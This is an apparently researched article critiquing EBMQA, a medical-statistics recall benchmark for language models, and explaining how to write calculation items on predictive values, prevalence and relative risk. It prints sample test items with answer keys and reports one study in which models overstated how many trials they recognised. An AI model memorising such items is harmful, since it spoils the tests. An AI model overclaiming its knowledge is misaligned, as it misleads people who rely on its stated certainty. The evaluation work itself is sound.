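| Risk factor | 59.3% (1,268 of 2,139) | 58.2% (1,391 of 2,388) |
| Association | 55.0% (906 of 1,646) | 49.5% (1,146 of 2,315) |
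| Incidence | 54.9% (720 of 1,312) | 53.9% (802 of 1,489) |
| The other eight types together | 60.3% (179 of 297) | 52.9% (305 of 577) |

The last row holds all of EBMQA's results on specificity, likelihood ratios, predictive values, relative risk and prevalence. These results make up 2% of the numerical answers from Claude 3 Opus and 3% of those from GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus gave an average of 37 answers for each of the eight types, which leaves a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way on each. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of how well either model knew likelihood ratios or predictive values.

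Avnat and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap between semantic and numerical questions, which was 7 points for Claude 3 Opus and 12 for GPT-4. They argue that tokenization, the splitting of text into chunks before a model processes it, inherently limits how well language models handle numbers. The run does not test that explanation, because the numerical questions required a model to choose a range, not to produce or calculate a number. The two kinds of question also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to numbers. Some semantic questions have only two options, such as which sex is more likely to have osteoarthritis, and the fractional total for Claude 3 Opus (1,592.78 correct) shows that partly correct answers earned partial credit. A fair comparison would need the same number of options and the same scoring for both kinds of question.

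### Six people and 100 questions

For a human comparison, the team drew 100 numerical questions at random and gave them to two physicians and four medical students in their clinical years, all aged 28 to 35. They first answered with the "I do not know" option available, then had to guess wherever they had used it. They averaged 82.3% on the first pass and 78.2% with the forced guesses.

On the same questions, averaged over four orderings of the options, Claude 3 Opus scored 64.3% and GPT-4 scored 55.8%. Without the "I do not know" option, they scored 59.3% and 53.3%. Choosing at random would give 33%. Always choosing the most common answer, which requires no medical knowledge, would give 47%, only about 9 points below GPT-4's 55.8%.

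The 18-point gap between the people and the better model is too large to be explained by chance, but it is mostly a gap on sensitivity items. If the random draw matched the whole set, no more than about seven of the 100 questions came from the eight small types. The methods section also omits how the team recruited the six people and whether they could look anything up, and both matter in a test of memory.

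The human score is also the best evidence that the answer key is reasonable. Six people could not have matched the reference answers 82% of the time if those answers were mostly noise. Faulty answers might explain some of the 18% that the people missed, but they can't easily explain the 36% that Claude 3 Opus missed. All six people chose the correct range for how often fistula occurs in diverticulitis, and both models got it wrong. The ranges were below 5%, 5% to 54% and above 54%, so a rough clinical sense of the frequency was enough.

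### Weak points in the design

The asthma item shows the most serious fault, the missing comparison group. Suppose that 40% of a study's asthma patients were breathless at rest. If the comparison group were healthy volunteers, of whom 1% were breathless, the ratio would be 40. If it were patients with heart failure, of whom 50% were breathless, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio of 40 falls in the top range and 0.8 in the third, so either answer could be right, depending on the study. The fault comes from the template, which has slots for a disorder, a population and a finding but not for a comparison group.

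Wide source ranges cause a different kind of error, because the reference value is the midpoint between a low and a high estimate, however far apart they are. If one study found a symptom in 2% of patients and another in 60%, the midpoint is 31% and the correct answer is "between 5% and 54%". A model that gave the range matching either study would be marked wrong, while one that guessed the middle range would be marked right. For ratios, the simple midpoint also tends to be too high. The midpoint between likelihood ratios of 1 and 7 is 4, which falls in the top range of the asthma item, but their geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is 2.6, one range lower.

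Averaging duplicates has the same effect. It hides disagreements between the studies, though Avnat and colleagues write that it leaves no contradictions in the set.

Very different answers can fall in the same range. An LR+ of 4 and an LR+ of 18 both count as "greater than 3.7", but for a patient with a 10% chance of disease, the first raises it to 31% and the second to 67%. A doctor might reasonably order another test in the first case and start treatment in the second. Yet 3.6 and 3.8 fall in different ranges although they lead to almost the same probability, 29% and 30%. The middle range for sensitivity also groups very different findings together. With a specificity of 95%, a finding with a sensitivity of 5% is useless (LR+ 1), while one with a sensitivity of 50% has an LR+ of 10.

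Wide ranges do have one advantage, because the correct answer can stay the same when sources disagree about the true figure. Avnat, Samin and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Evidence-Based Clinical Intake Tools*, compared Kahun's figures with data from 2,550 patients of an American online health service. For 443 pairs of a symptom and a disorder, they divided the prevalence in Kahun's graph by the one they observed. The median ratio was 1.04, so the graph was not biased overall, but the two figures were within 15% of each other for only 85 pairs (19%). The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.61 to 2.27. At those limits, a symptom that the graph puts at 30% would have occurred in 49% or 13% of the patients. Both figures are in the middle range, so the item's correct answer would not change.

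The comparison does not prove that the graph is wrong. The patients had a median age of 35 and saw doctors only online, and the disorders appear to be the ones that Kahun's own tool suggested. Published studies of hospital patients would give different figures, so a recall item has to name its population. A question that mentions only "patients with diverticulitis" doesn't specify whether they came from a family practice or a surgical ward. The example prompt in the preprint's appendix omits even the disease. It asks about painful urination "in female patients", whereas MedCity News, quoting a news release, presents the question as being about women with urinary tract infections.

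A designer could fix the asthma item and keep it multiple choice. The question would name the study, the patients (for example, adults who came to an emergency department short of breath) and the comparison (those whose breathlessness had another cause). The answer ranges would split where the meaning for a patient changes, such as at 10, the usual threshold for strong evidence, and one range would cover ratios close to 1.

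Outsiders can't check how many items have these faults, because the dataset is available only on request from the corresponding author. Some of the underlying figures may also be unpublished. Ben-Shabat and colleagues explain that Kahun's algorithm usually has to estimate figures missing from the literature, though Avnat and colleagues state that citations support every correct numerical answer.

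Kahun paid for the study and employs 11 of its 15 authors, as the article discloses. The company has an interest in the result because its product offers doctors the sourced figures that general-purpose models got wrong. Its chief executive told MedCity News that models need to "incorporate verified and domain-specific sources in their data". This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent run, which the restricted data make harder.

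### Recall in newer models

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now outdated, and nobody appears to have published EBMQA results for their successors. Medical exam scores can't replace those results. Vals AI's *MedQA* page, a leaderboard for medical questions, had closed to new models by April 2026 because the best ones were scoring above 96%. Even in 2024, exam scores were a poor guide to performance on EBMQA. Avnat and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 scored 80.0% and Claude 3 Opus 83.6% on Japan's medical licensing exam, more than 20 points above their scores on EBMQA's numerical questions.

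Two recall tests from 2025 suggest that the weakness outlasted those two models. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, which tests medical facts one at a time, accuracy was only 41% on signs and symptoms, one of the worst categories. Many of the errors involved terms that are rare in the medical literature, such as asterixis, a flapping tremor of the hands. Models may also do poorly on questions like EBMQA's, since 30,152 of its items are about symptoms and signs. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, which is closer to EBMQA in subject, tests what models know about how characteristics are distributed in real populations, including who is at risk of a disease. It concludes that this knowledge is "quite poor".

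*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested recall of individual documents by giving four models the designs of 675 late-stage cancer trials without the titles, registry numbers or enrolment figures. Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. These numbers can't be guessed from a trial's design, so the models had memorised them. When the models gave a definite answer about whether a trial had been completed or stopped early, it matched the registry 72% to 87% of the time.

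The same models judged their own memory poorly. Depending on the model, they claimed to recognise 89% to 99% of the trials, but 30% to 53% of the trials they remembered as stopped early had run to completion. Adding an "I do not know" option to a recall item therefore does not guarantee that a model will use it when it should.

The strongest recall result on a clinical number comes from *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026). The score estimates a patient's risk of having a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, by adding points for findings such as a fast heart rate or active cancer. Heston and Hwang gave Claude Opus 4.8 the list of findings without naming the score and asked it to assign a weight to each. Its weights matched the published points exactly in all 20 attempts, including 10 in which they had reworded and reordered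 the list.

They then gave the model every possible combination of findings, 384 imaginary patients in all, and asked whether the risk was low, intermediate or high. The model's answer matched the score for 63% of the patients when the description listed only the findings that were present, and for 42% when it also listed the absent ones. In the second format, it rated about a quarter of the score's high-risk patients as low risk. The score is only a reference for comparison and doesn't prove who had a clot, and the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which left the model little room to add up the points. Even so, the model could recall every number in the rule but often failed to apply it, which no recall item would have revealed.

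## Writing calculation items on predictive values and prevalence

EBMQA's answers came from a private database, so readers have to trust them, but they can check the answer to a calculation item from the numbers in the question. A program can write thousands of these items, though writing informative ones takes more thought. In a good set, each misunderstanding leads to a different wrong number. Prevalence is the most useful input to vary.

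### One test at four prevalences

In this example, 100,000 people in each of four populations take the invented test, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 99.99% |

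The number of false positives hardly changes across the last three rows, because most people in those populations are healthy and the test wrongly marks 5% of them as positive. The number of true positives falls in proportion to the prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, there are about 55 false positives for every true positive.

The NPV rises as the disease gets rarer, so a high NPV for a rare disease is weak evidence that the test is good. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a person has a 99.9% chance of not having the disease before taking the test. An item that asks for the NPV in that population is nearly useless, since a model can subtract the prevalence from 100% and be within a tenth of a percentage point of the answer. It is better to ask for the chance of disease after a negative result, which is 9.5% in the first row and 0.01% in the last.

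### When sensitivity and specificity move too

The table keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence falls by a factor of 500. In real tests, both vary between groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call this variation the "spectrum effect" in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and most of a test's errors occur in people close to the cut-off. A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy ones includes few such people, so the test looks better than it will in ordinary use.

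Their hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence of infection, the PPV is 78% with the hospital figures and 50% with the population figures. Likelihood ratios can also differ between groups. For example, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had an LR+ of 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure and 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure.

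The largest body of evidence comes from *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 6,909 accuracy studies from Cochrane reviews. Murad and colleagues sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. The odds that a test caught a case were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. If the invented test's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity came from a low-prevalence setting, shifts of that size would change them to about 93% and 90%, and the LR+ would fall from 18 to about 9. Murad and colleagues suspect that prevalence is a proxy for how advanced the disease is in the patients studied. Only 14 of the 92 reviews discussed the problem.

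A prevalence sweep therefore needs a sentence in the prompt such as "Assume that the sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group." Without it, a model would be marked wrong for the clinically sound answer that a hospital's figures may not apply to a screening programme.

### The doctors who said 95%

This calculation became a classic test because doctors got it wrong. In 1978, Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 students, house officers and physicians at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate (the share of healthy people it marks positive) of 5%. The question was how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. The most common answer, given by 27 people, was 95%, as Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004) recount in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*. Only 11 gave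 the expected answer of 2%.

Researchers repeated the question in 2014 with 61 physicians, hospital staff and students. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 (23%) got it right, and Greenspun (2015), in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*, quotes the 2014 paper's finding that 27 said 95%. The difference from the 18% who got it right in the original study could easily be due to chance.

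The question never gives the test's sensitivity, which matters to anyone who reuses it. The answer of 2% assumes that the test catches every case. If it caught half of them, the answer would be 1%. An answer of 95% is still wrong, since 2% is the highest possible value, but a model that replies "at most 2%, depending on the sensitivity" has given a better answer than the answer key.

Other studies of health professionals found similar results. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* found 13 studies that reported how many participants estimated the post-test probability correctly. The share ranged from 0% to 61%, and those who got it wrong usually overestimated it. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also cite a German questionnaire in which only 13 of 50 doctors realised that a higher prevalence means a higher PPV, although the question required no calculation.

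Hoffrage and Gigerenzer ran the best-known experiment, with 48 physicians who had practised for 14 years on average. Each physician worked through four diagnostic problems, two with percentages and two with counts. In one problem, 0.3% of the people given a stool test have colorectal cancer. The test detects half of the cancers and gives a false positive in 3% of people without cancer, so the PPV is 4.8%. Only one of the 24 physicians who saw percentages came close, and their answers ranged from 1% to 99% (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015, *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*). Of the 24 who saw counts, 16 were right. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998) reports that, over all four problems, the physicians got 10% of the answers right with percentages and 46% with counts.

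The interviewer asked the physicians to explain their working, so their errors in reasoning were recorded. One clinic director with 32 years of experience added the sensitivity to the false positive rate in the mammography problem (80% + 10%) and got 90%. On the next problem he called the prevalence irrelevant, then multiplied it by the sensitivity and stopped there. He solved both problems that used counts.

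### Why counts help people

The counts in that experiment were natural frequencies, which come from dividing one group of people by disease status and then by test result. In the colorectal problem, 30 of every 10,000 people have cancer. Of those 30, 15 test positive, as do 300 of the 9,970 without cancer, so the PPV is 15 / (15 + 300). With percentages, the reader first has to multiply the sensitivity by 0.3% and the false positive rate by 99.7%. The counts already reflect the prevalence, because the group without cancer is about 332 times the size of the group with it.

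Whole numbers alone do not have this effect. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer warn against converting each percentage separately into a count out of 10,000, which would turn the sensitivity into 5,000 and the false positive rate into 300. Each count then refers to a separate group of 10,000, so the reader still has to weight them by prevalence.

Researchers disagree about the deeper reason that counts help. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer suggest that human minds evolved to learn from events they could count, long before percentages existed. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, review a rival view that counts make it easy to see the sick people with a positive result as part of everyone with a positive result. They also describe a version of the Harvard question with counts, which 72% of participants solved, compared with 18% for the original. But that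 version also states that the test never misses a case, which the original leaves out, so some of the gain may come from this added information and not from the format.

Neither explanation gives a reason to expect a large effect in language models. But a model given counts has two fewer multiplications to do, which may matter when it has to answer immediately.

### Building an item family

The items start from a template: "In a group of people, P% have disease X. A test is positive in S% of those who have the disease and in F% of those who do not. Someone from the group tests positive. What is the probability that this person has the disease?" A program draws the three numbers and calculates the answer.

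The items need new numbers because the famous problems and their answers are common in the text that models learn from. The Harvard question has appeared in a leading journal, in later reviews, in news stories and on a blog run by NEJM, the journal that first published it. A model that answers 2% may have calculated the figure or repeated a memorized answer, and changing one number can show which. If the Harvard item gives the test a sensitivity of 60%, the correct answer falls to 1.2%, and a model that still gives 2% is probably repeating a memorized answer. Similarly, raising the prevalence in the mammography problem from 1% to 2% raises the correct answer from 7.8% to 14.5%.

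A model could also have learnt that the answers to these puzzles are surprisingly low without learning how to calculate them. A few items should therefore have a high prevalence. With a prevalence of 50%, the answer to the mammography problem is 89%, and a model that relies on the usual pattern may give too low a figure.

The choice of numbers also determines whether a wrong answer can be traced to its cause. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, three different errors give nearly the same answer. Repeating the specificity gives 95%, as does adding the sensitivity to the false positive rate, and applying Bayes' rule as if sick and healthy people were equally common gives 94.7%. With a prevalence of 6%, a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 12%, the same three errors give 88%, 82% and 85.4%.

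| Reply | What probably happened |
| --- | --- |
| 27.1% | Correct: 4.2 / (4.2 + 11.28) |
| 70% | Repeated the sensitivity |
| 88% | Repeated the specificity |
| 82% | Added the sensitivity to the false positive rate |
| 85.4% | Used Bayes' rule as if half the group were sick |
| 4.2% | Multiplied the sensitivity by the prevalence and stopped |
| 6% | Repeated the prevalence |

The program that generates the numbers can reject any set in which two of these replies would be within a percentage point of each other. The variants below reuse the 90% and 95% test only so that their answers can be compared with those in the first table.

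The prevalence sweep repeats the same question at prevalences of 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A model that neglects the base rate gives roughly the same answer all four times, which is far more convincing evidence of this error than one wrong answer. The four items should count as one unit, because a model that always answers 95% gets the 50% item right.

Items can also ask whether the PPV rises or falls when one of its inputs changes. Steib, Krauss and colleagues (2023) tested 229 students on this in *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations*. They point out that supplying the new value creates another calculation, so some of their questions said only that an input was larger or smaller. A comparison works well for a model. For example, if a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and the prevalence is 1%, would the PPV rise more with a sensitivity of 100% or a specificity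 of 99%? The better sensitivity raises it from 15.4% to 16.8%, and the better specificity raises it to 47.6%. This item is most useful with a model that has to answer immediately, since one that can write out its working will calculate both values.

The next version of the item uses counts instead of percentages: "Of 10,000 people, 1,000 have the disease, and 900 of them test positive. Of the 9,000 without it, 450 test positive. What share of the people who test positive have the disease?" A model that gets this right and the percentage version wrong can divide but cannot set up Bayes' rule. A third version can use the misleading counts that Hoffrage and Gigerenzer warn about: 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, and the test is positive in 900 of 1,000 sick people and 50 of 1,000 healthy ones. A model that divides 900 by 950 and answers 94.7% has treated the sick and healthy groups as equal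 in size.

Adding an irrelevant number to an item tests whether the model can pick out the figures it needs. A second prevalence works better than the price of the test, which would be too easy to ignore. For example, the item could include this text: "The disease affects 2% of the country's population. At this clinic, 10% of patients have it." For a patient from the clinic, the answer is still 66.7%, and a reply of 26.9% means that the model used the national figure.

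The inverse question gives the PPV and asks for the prevalence, for example, "At what prevalence would a positive result mean a 50% chance of disease?" A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and the LR+ is 18, so the pre-test odds must be 1 to 18. That is a prevalence of 1/19, or 5.3%. A reply of 5.6% is 1/18, which means that the model reported the odds as a probability. A loose scoring rule would accept both figures because they are so close. A weaker test makes a better item because the two answers are further apart. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 12%, the correct answer is 14.6% and the mistaken one is 17.1%.

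If an item gives the sensitivity and specificity but not the prevalence, the right reply is that the PPV cannot be calculated. It could be 1.8% or 94.7%, as the first table shows. A model that answers 94.7% has assumed, without stating it, that half the people are sick. The disease must be invented, because a model could use a remembered prevalence for a real one, and the item would then test recall. The Harvard question omits the sensitivity instead, but the answer must still lie between 0% and 2%, so "cannot be answered" would be too harsh a key.

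### Two tests in a row

Suppose a patient tests positive on two tests, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the prevalence is 10%. Multiplying the prior odds by 18 twice gives 36 to 1, a probability of 97.3%. This is correct only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among sick people, and separately among healthy people, the first result doesn't change the probability of the second.

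Tests often fail that condition. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure that can also be high in kidney failure. If kidney failure caused one false positive, it will probably cause another when the laboratory repeats the test. The item therefore has to specify how the second result depends on the first. Here are the three possibilities in a population of 10,000.

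| What the item says about the second test | Sick people positive twice | Healthy people positive twice | Chance of disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is independent of the first | 810 | 22.5 | 97.3% |
| Of those positive the first time, it is positive in 95% of the sick and 40% of the healthy | 855 | 180 | 82.6% |
| Nothing | 800 to 900 | 0 to 450 | 64% to 100% |

A model that answers 97.3% to the second version has multiplied automatically. The correct reply to the third version is that the answer depends on how the tests overlap, but a model that says it is assuming independence and then calculates 97.3% should get most of the credit.

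A published two-test problem shows how easily the independence assumption gets lost. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, asked medical students how likely breast cancer is in a woman with a positive mammogram and a positive sonogram. The count version gives the number of women with a positive mammogram who also have a positive sonogram, so the answer is 76 out of 150, or about 51%. The percentage version gives each test's error rates separately and doesn't state that the tests are independent. An evaluator who used both versions to compare formats might mark a careful model down for noticing the missing assumption.

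### How models have done

BLInD, a dataset built by Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) for *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, is the closest thing to such a family outside medicine. A program draws random probabilities for two to ten linked events with names such as "Green" and "Pink", describes them in template sentences and computes the exact answer. Some of the two-event items have the same structure as a predictive value problem. Counting answers within one percentage point as correct, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 44% of the two-event items right when it had to answer directly and 79% when it explained its steps. With ten events, it got 6% right when it explained its steps.

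GPT-4 extracted the numbers correctly every time. It solved all the two-event items when it wrote Python code for a computer to run, and it scored 98% across items of all sizes when it translated the problems into a language for probabilistic logic. It could set up the problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic, which a calculator can prevent.

BLInD's numbers would not suit a medical set because it draws every probability evenly between 1% and 99%. Only about one item in eleven therefore starts with a probability below 10%, where base-rate neglect causes the largest errors. In about half of the two-event problems, the "test" is also more often positive in the healthy than in the sick. A medical version should draw more low prevalences and keep the sensitivity above the false positive rate. BLInD's plain wording seems to be a smaller problem. The dataset *QUITE* (2024) criticises its template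 sentences and uses more varied language, but Nafar and colleagues found that results depended on the number of linked events, and that problems with natural-sounding stories gave much the same results as small BLInD problems.

In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reran old experiments with several generations of ChatGPT. The player sees balls drawn from one of two bingo cages, knows how likely each cage was to be picked, and has to say which one the balls came from. They scored "efficiency", the player's expected winnings as a share of what a perfect user of Bayes' rule would win. GPT-3.5 ignored the starting probabilities and reached 75%. GPT-4 reached 93% and made mostly algebraic mistakes, GPT-4o reached 99%, and a small trial of o1, an early reasoning model, came close to 100%. Human players reached 96%, although only about half of them reasoned in even a roughly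 Bayesian way. A player can choose the likelier cage even with a badly wrong probability, which is a good reason to ask a model for the PPV itself and not only whether the patient probably has the disease.

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on clinical cases designed to trigger ten known biases. Base-rate neglect was the one bias the models did not clearly show. When interpreting a positive viral screening test, they corrected for false positives about equally often in both versions of the case (94% against 93%). They did much worse on cases with no formula to apply. They recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the prompt gave survival rates and 12% when it gave death rates. They rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of replies if the patient later died and in none if the patient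 recovered.

One screening case cannot show that GPT-4 generally avoids base-rate neglect, and the BLInD scores suggest that it would have made errors fairly often with fresh numbers. Base-rate neglect is also the bias whose textbook example is most likely to have appeared in a model's training data. The wider result is more worrying, because a model could pass every item in the family above and still be swayed by wording. In a follow-up, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added a warning about cognitive biases to the prompt. The replies grew 50% longer and mentioned biases over 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

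Reasoning models seem to use formulas more readily than counts. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) tested them on a children's puzzle about a card hidden near a cat that sometimes lies. The chance that the card is next to the cat is 18 out of 27. The models did not use natural frequencies unprompted, and used them inconsistently when asked to. Some models also reached opposite conclusions, but this is weak evidence of faulty probabilistic reasoning because they first had to work out from coordinates which object was nearest to the cat.

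Published tests of plain Bayesian word problems lag well behind the release of new models. The most recent evidence is the protein experiment by Filbry and colleagues, in which the 2026 open models that could write out their working made only numerical slips. For a leading model, a one-test item that supplies all the numbers is now mainly a control. Smaller models, and any model that has to answer without writing out its working, can still fail it. A strong model is more likely to fail items with missing information, as GPT-6 Sol's low score on unanswerable medical questions suggests.

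## Writing items on relative and absolute risk

A relative risk means little for a patient unless the baseline risk (the chance of the outcome without the treatment) is also known, just as a sensitivity means little without the prevalence. Multiplying the baseline risk by the relative risk gives the risk with treatment, and the number needed to treat (NNT) is one divided by the difference between the two risks. The table applies a relative risk of 0.75 to three groups.

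| Baseline risk | Risk with treatment | Absolute reduction | NNT | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 30% | 10 percentage points | 10 | 0.64 |
| 4% | 3% | 1 percentage point | 100 | 0.74 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | 0.75 |

*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* contrasts two statements of the same data on breast cancer screening: mammography cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, and one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of it. Both can be true only if about 4 women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer without screening.

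The simplest item gives a relative risk of 0.75 and asks for the number needed to treat at baselines of 4% and 0.4%. A model that gives the same answer twice has ignored the baseline. If that answer is 4, the model has divided 1 by the relative reduction of 0.25. The prompt should state that the relative risk is the same in both groups, since a treatment may work better in some patients than in others. It should also name the outcome. A drug that cuts deaths from 4% to 3% has a relative risk of 0.75 for death, but it raises survival from 96% to 97%, a ratio of 1.01.

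### One item for each error

| Error | Item | Correct reply | Reply that reveals the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading an odds ratio as a relative risk | A trial reports an odds ratio of 0.44 for relapse within a year. Of the untreated patients, 60% relapsed. What share of the treated patients relapsed? | 40% | 26% |
| Confusing relative with absolute reduction | Without a drug, 40% of patients relapse within a year. The drug's relative risk reduction is 25%. What share relapse with it? | 30% | 15% |
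| Reversing the comparison | Within a year, 30 of 200 patients on a new drug and 40 of 200 on an old one had a heart attack. What is the relative risk with the old drug compared with the new one? | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Ignoring the confidence interval | A trial found a relative risk of stroke of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.12). Does the drug prevent strokes? | The trial does not settle it | Yes, it prevents a quarter of them |
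| Ignoring the length of follow-up | Each year, 4% of untreated and 3% of treated patients who have not yet had a stroke have one. How many patients must take the drug for five years to spare one of them a stroke? | 24 | 100 |
| Treating an association as a cause | Over ten years, 3% of people who chose to take a vitamin had a heart attack, as did 4% of those who did not. If 1,000 of the non-takers had taken it, how many heart attacks would it have prevented? | The study cannot tell us | 10 |

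The odds ratio item comes from a trial in which 40% of treated and 60% of untreated patients relapsed. The relative risk is 0.67 and the odds ratio is 0.44, so someone who confuses them will think the drug cuts the risk by more than half instead of by a third. To answer correctly, a model has to turn 60% into odds of 1.5, multiply by 0.44 to get 0.66, and turn that back into a probability, 0.66 / 1.66, or about 40%. The wrong answer, 26%, comes from multiplying 60% by 0.44 as if the odds ratio were a relative risk.

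This item works only if the event is common, because at a baseline of 4% the right and wrong methods both give a risk of about 1.8%. A harder version leaves out the 60% baseline risk. The model can then give only a range for the relative risk, from 0.44 if relapse is very rare to 1 if nearly everyone relapses.

A high baseline also makes the second error easier to detect. A model that subtracts 25 points from 40% gets a believable 15%, but with a baseline of 4% it would get −21% and probably correct the mistake. In the item on reversed comparisons, an answer of 1.25 means that the model turned a 25% fall into a 25% rise, and 1.42 is the odds ratio.

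The confidence interval item has two wrong replies, "the drug does not work" and "it prevents a quarter of strokes". Both go equally far beyond the data, because at a baseline of 4% the interval runs from 20 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients to about 5 more. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that reanalyse biomedical data, includes an example of why the form of the reply matters. A study of blood magnesium and depression found an odds ratio of 0.92 (0.83 to 1.03), which its authors interpreted as no association. An agent running GLM 5.3 reached nearly the same figures and wrote that there was no statistically significant association, but it entered "negative" in the answer field for the direction of the effect. A designer who scores only that field would mark a sound interpretation wrong, so the field needs an option for "no clear direction".

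In the follow-up item, 18.5% of untreated patients and 14.1% of treated patients have a stroke over the five years, a difference of 4.3 points. A model that gives a number needed to treat of 100 has used the one-year figure. A model that gives 20 has divided that figure by five without removing patients who have already had a stroke from the following year's count.

The vitamin item needs a second version in which researchers assign people to the vitamin at random and 10 is the correct estimate. Without that version, a model could score full marks by objecting to every question about prevention.

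### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published results on a full set of items like these. The closest studies each cover part of the set, and most tested models that are now old.

The best calculation result concerns the E-value, a measure of how easily something else could explain an association. People who take vitamins may also exercise more, for example, and exercise may be what protects them. A factor like this, linked to both the exposure and the outcome, is a confounder. If a confounder's relative risks with the exposure and with the outcome are both smaller than the E-value, it cannot account for the whole association. The formula is:

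E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value formula uses 1 / RR when the relative risk (RR) is below 1. For the vitamin, 1 / 0.75 is 1.33, which gives an E-value of 2. Exercise could account for the whole difference if vitamin takers were twice as likely to exercise and exercise halved the risk of a heart attack. A higher E-value makes such an explanation less plausible.

Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four chatbots 11 effect sizes from four published studies and asked for the E-values without supplying the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the published value every time. DeepSeek V3 never did, though its errors were small (−0.01 to 0.23). The article prints the formula without the step for relative risks below 1, which four of the 11 effects require. For the smallest of these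 effects, a relative risk of 0.94, the printed formula gives 1.18, while the published E-value is 1.32. A designer who copied the printed formula into an answer key would mark the three chatbots' correct answers for that effect wrong.

Doing 11 calculations with one formula is a poor test of judgment, and the same study shows that judgment is hard to score. The chatbots also had to say whether confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain each association. DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times. Claude's answers are exactly what two cut-offs on the E-value would produce, so they are not evidence that it weighed the particular confounders in each study. There is also no firm reference answer. A study of smoking and lung scarring had concluded that confounding was implausible as an explanation for all three of its associations, but all four chatbots answered "possibly"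 for the two weaker ones.

Older models often rated treatments as effective when the data showed no effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 medical scenarios for *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients who did or did not take a treatment and did or did not recover. The recovery rate was the same with and without treatment. On a scale from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33. GPT-4o mini never gave a rating of 0.

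Those ratings probably overstate the error. Equal recovery among 20 patients doesn't prove that a treatment does nothing, models may avoid the end of a scale, and a long list of patients also tests counting. The set has no scenarios with a working treatment, so it can't show whether the models could tell working treatments from useless ones. A cleaner item gives the totals: "Of 100 patients who took a pill, 40 recovered. Of 100 who did not, 40 recovered. By how many percentage points did the pill change the chance of recovery?" A reply of 40 shows that the model ignored the comparison group.

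Confounding can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose these are the recovery figures for a drug:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young patients | 240 of 300 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Old patients | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| All patients | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |

A drug can look helpful overall but do worse in both age groups if young patients, who mostly recover anyway, took it more often. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this effect, Simpson's paradox, as one of 15 challenges in its CausalPitfalls benchmark. Each challenge has five questions, and the harder questions give fewer hints. The easiest names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

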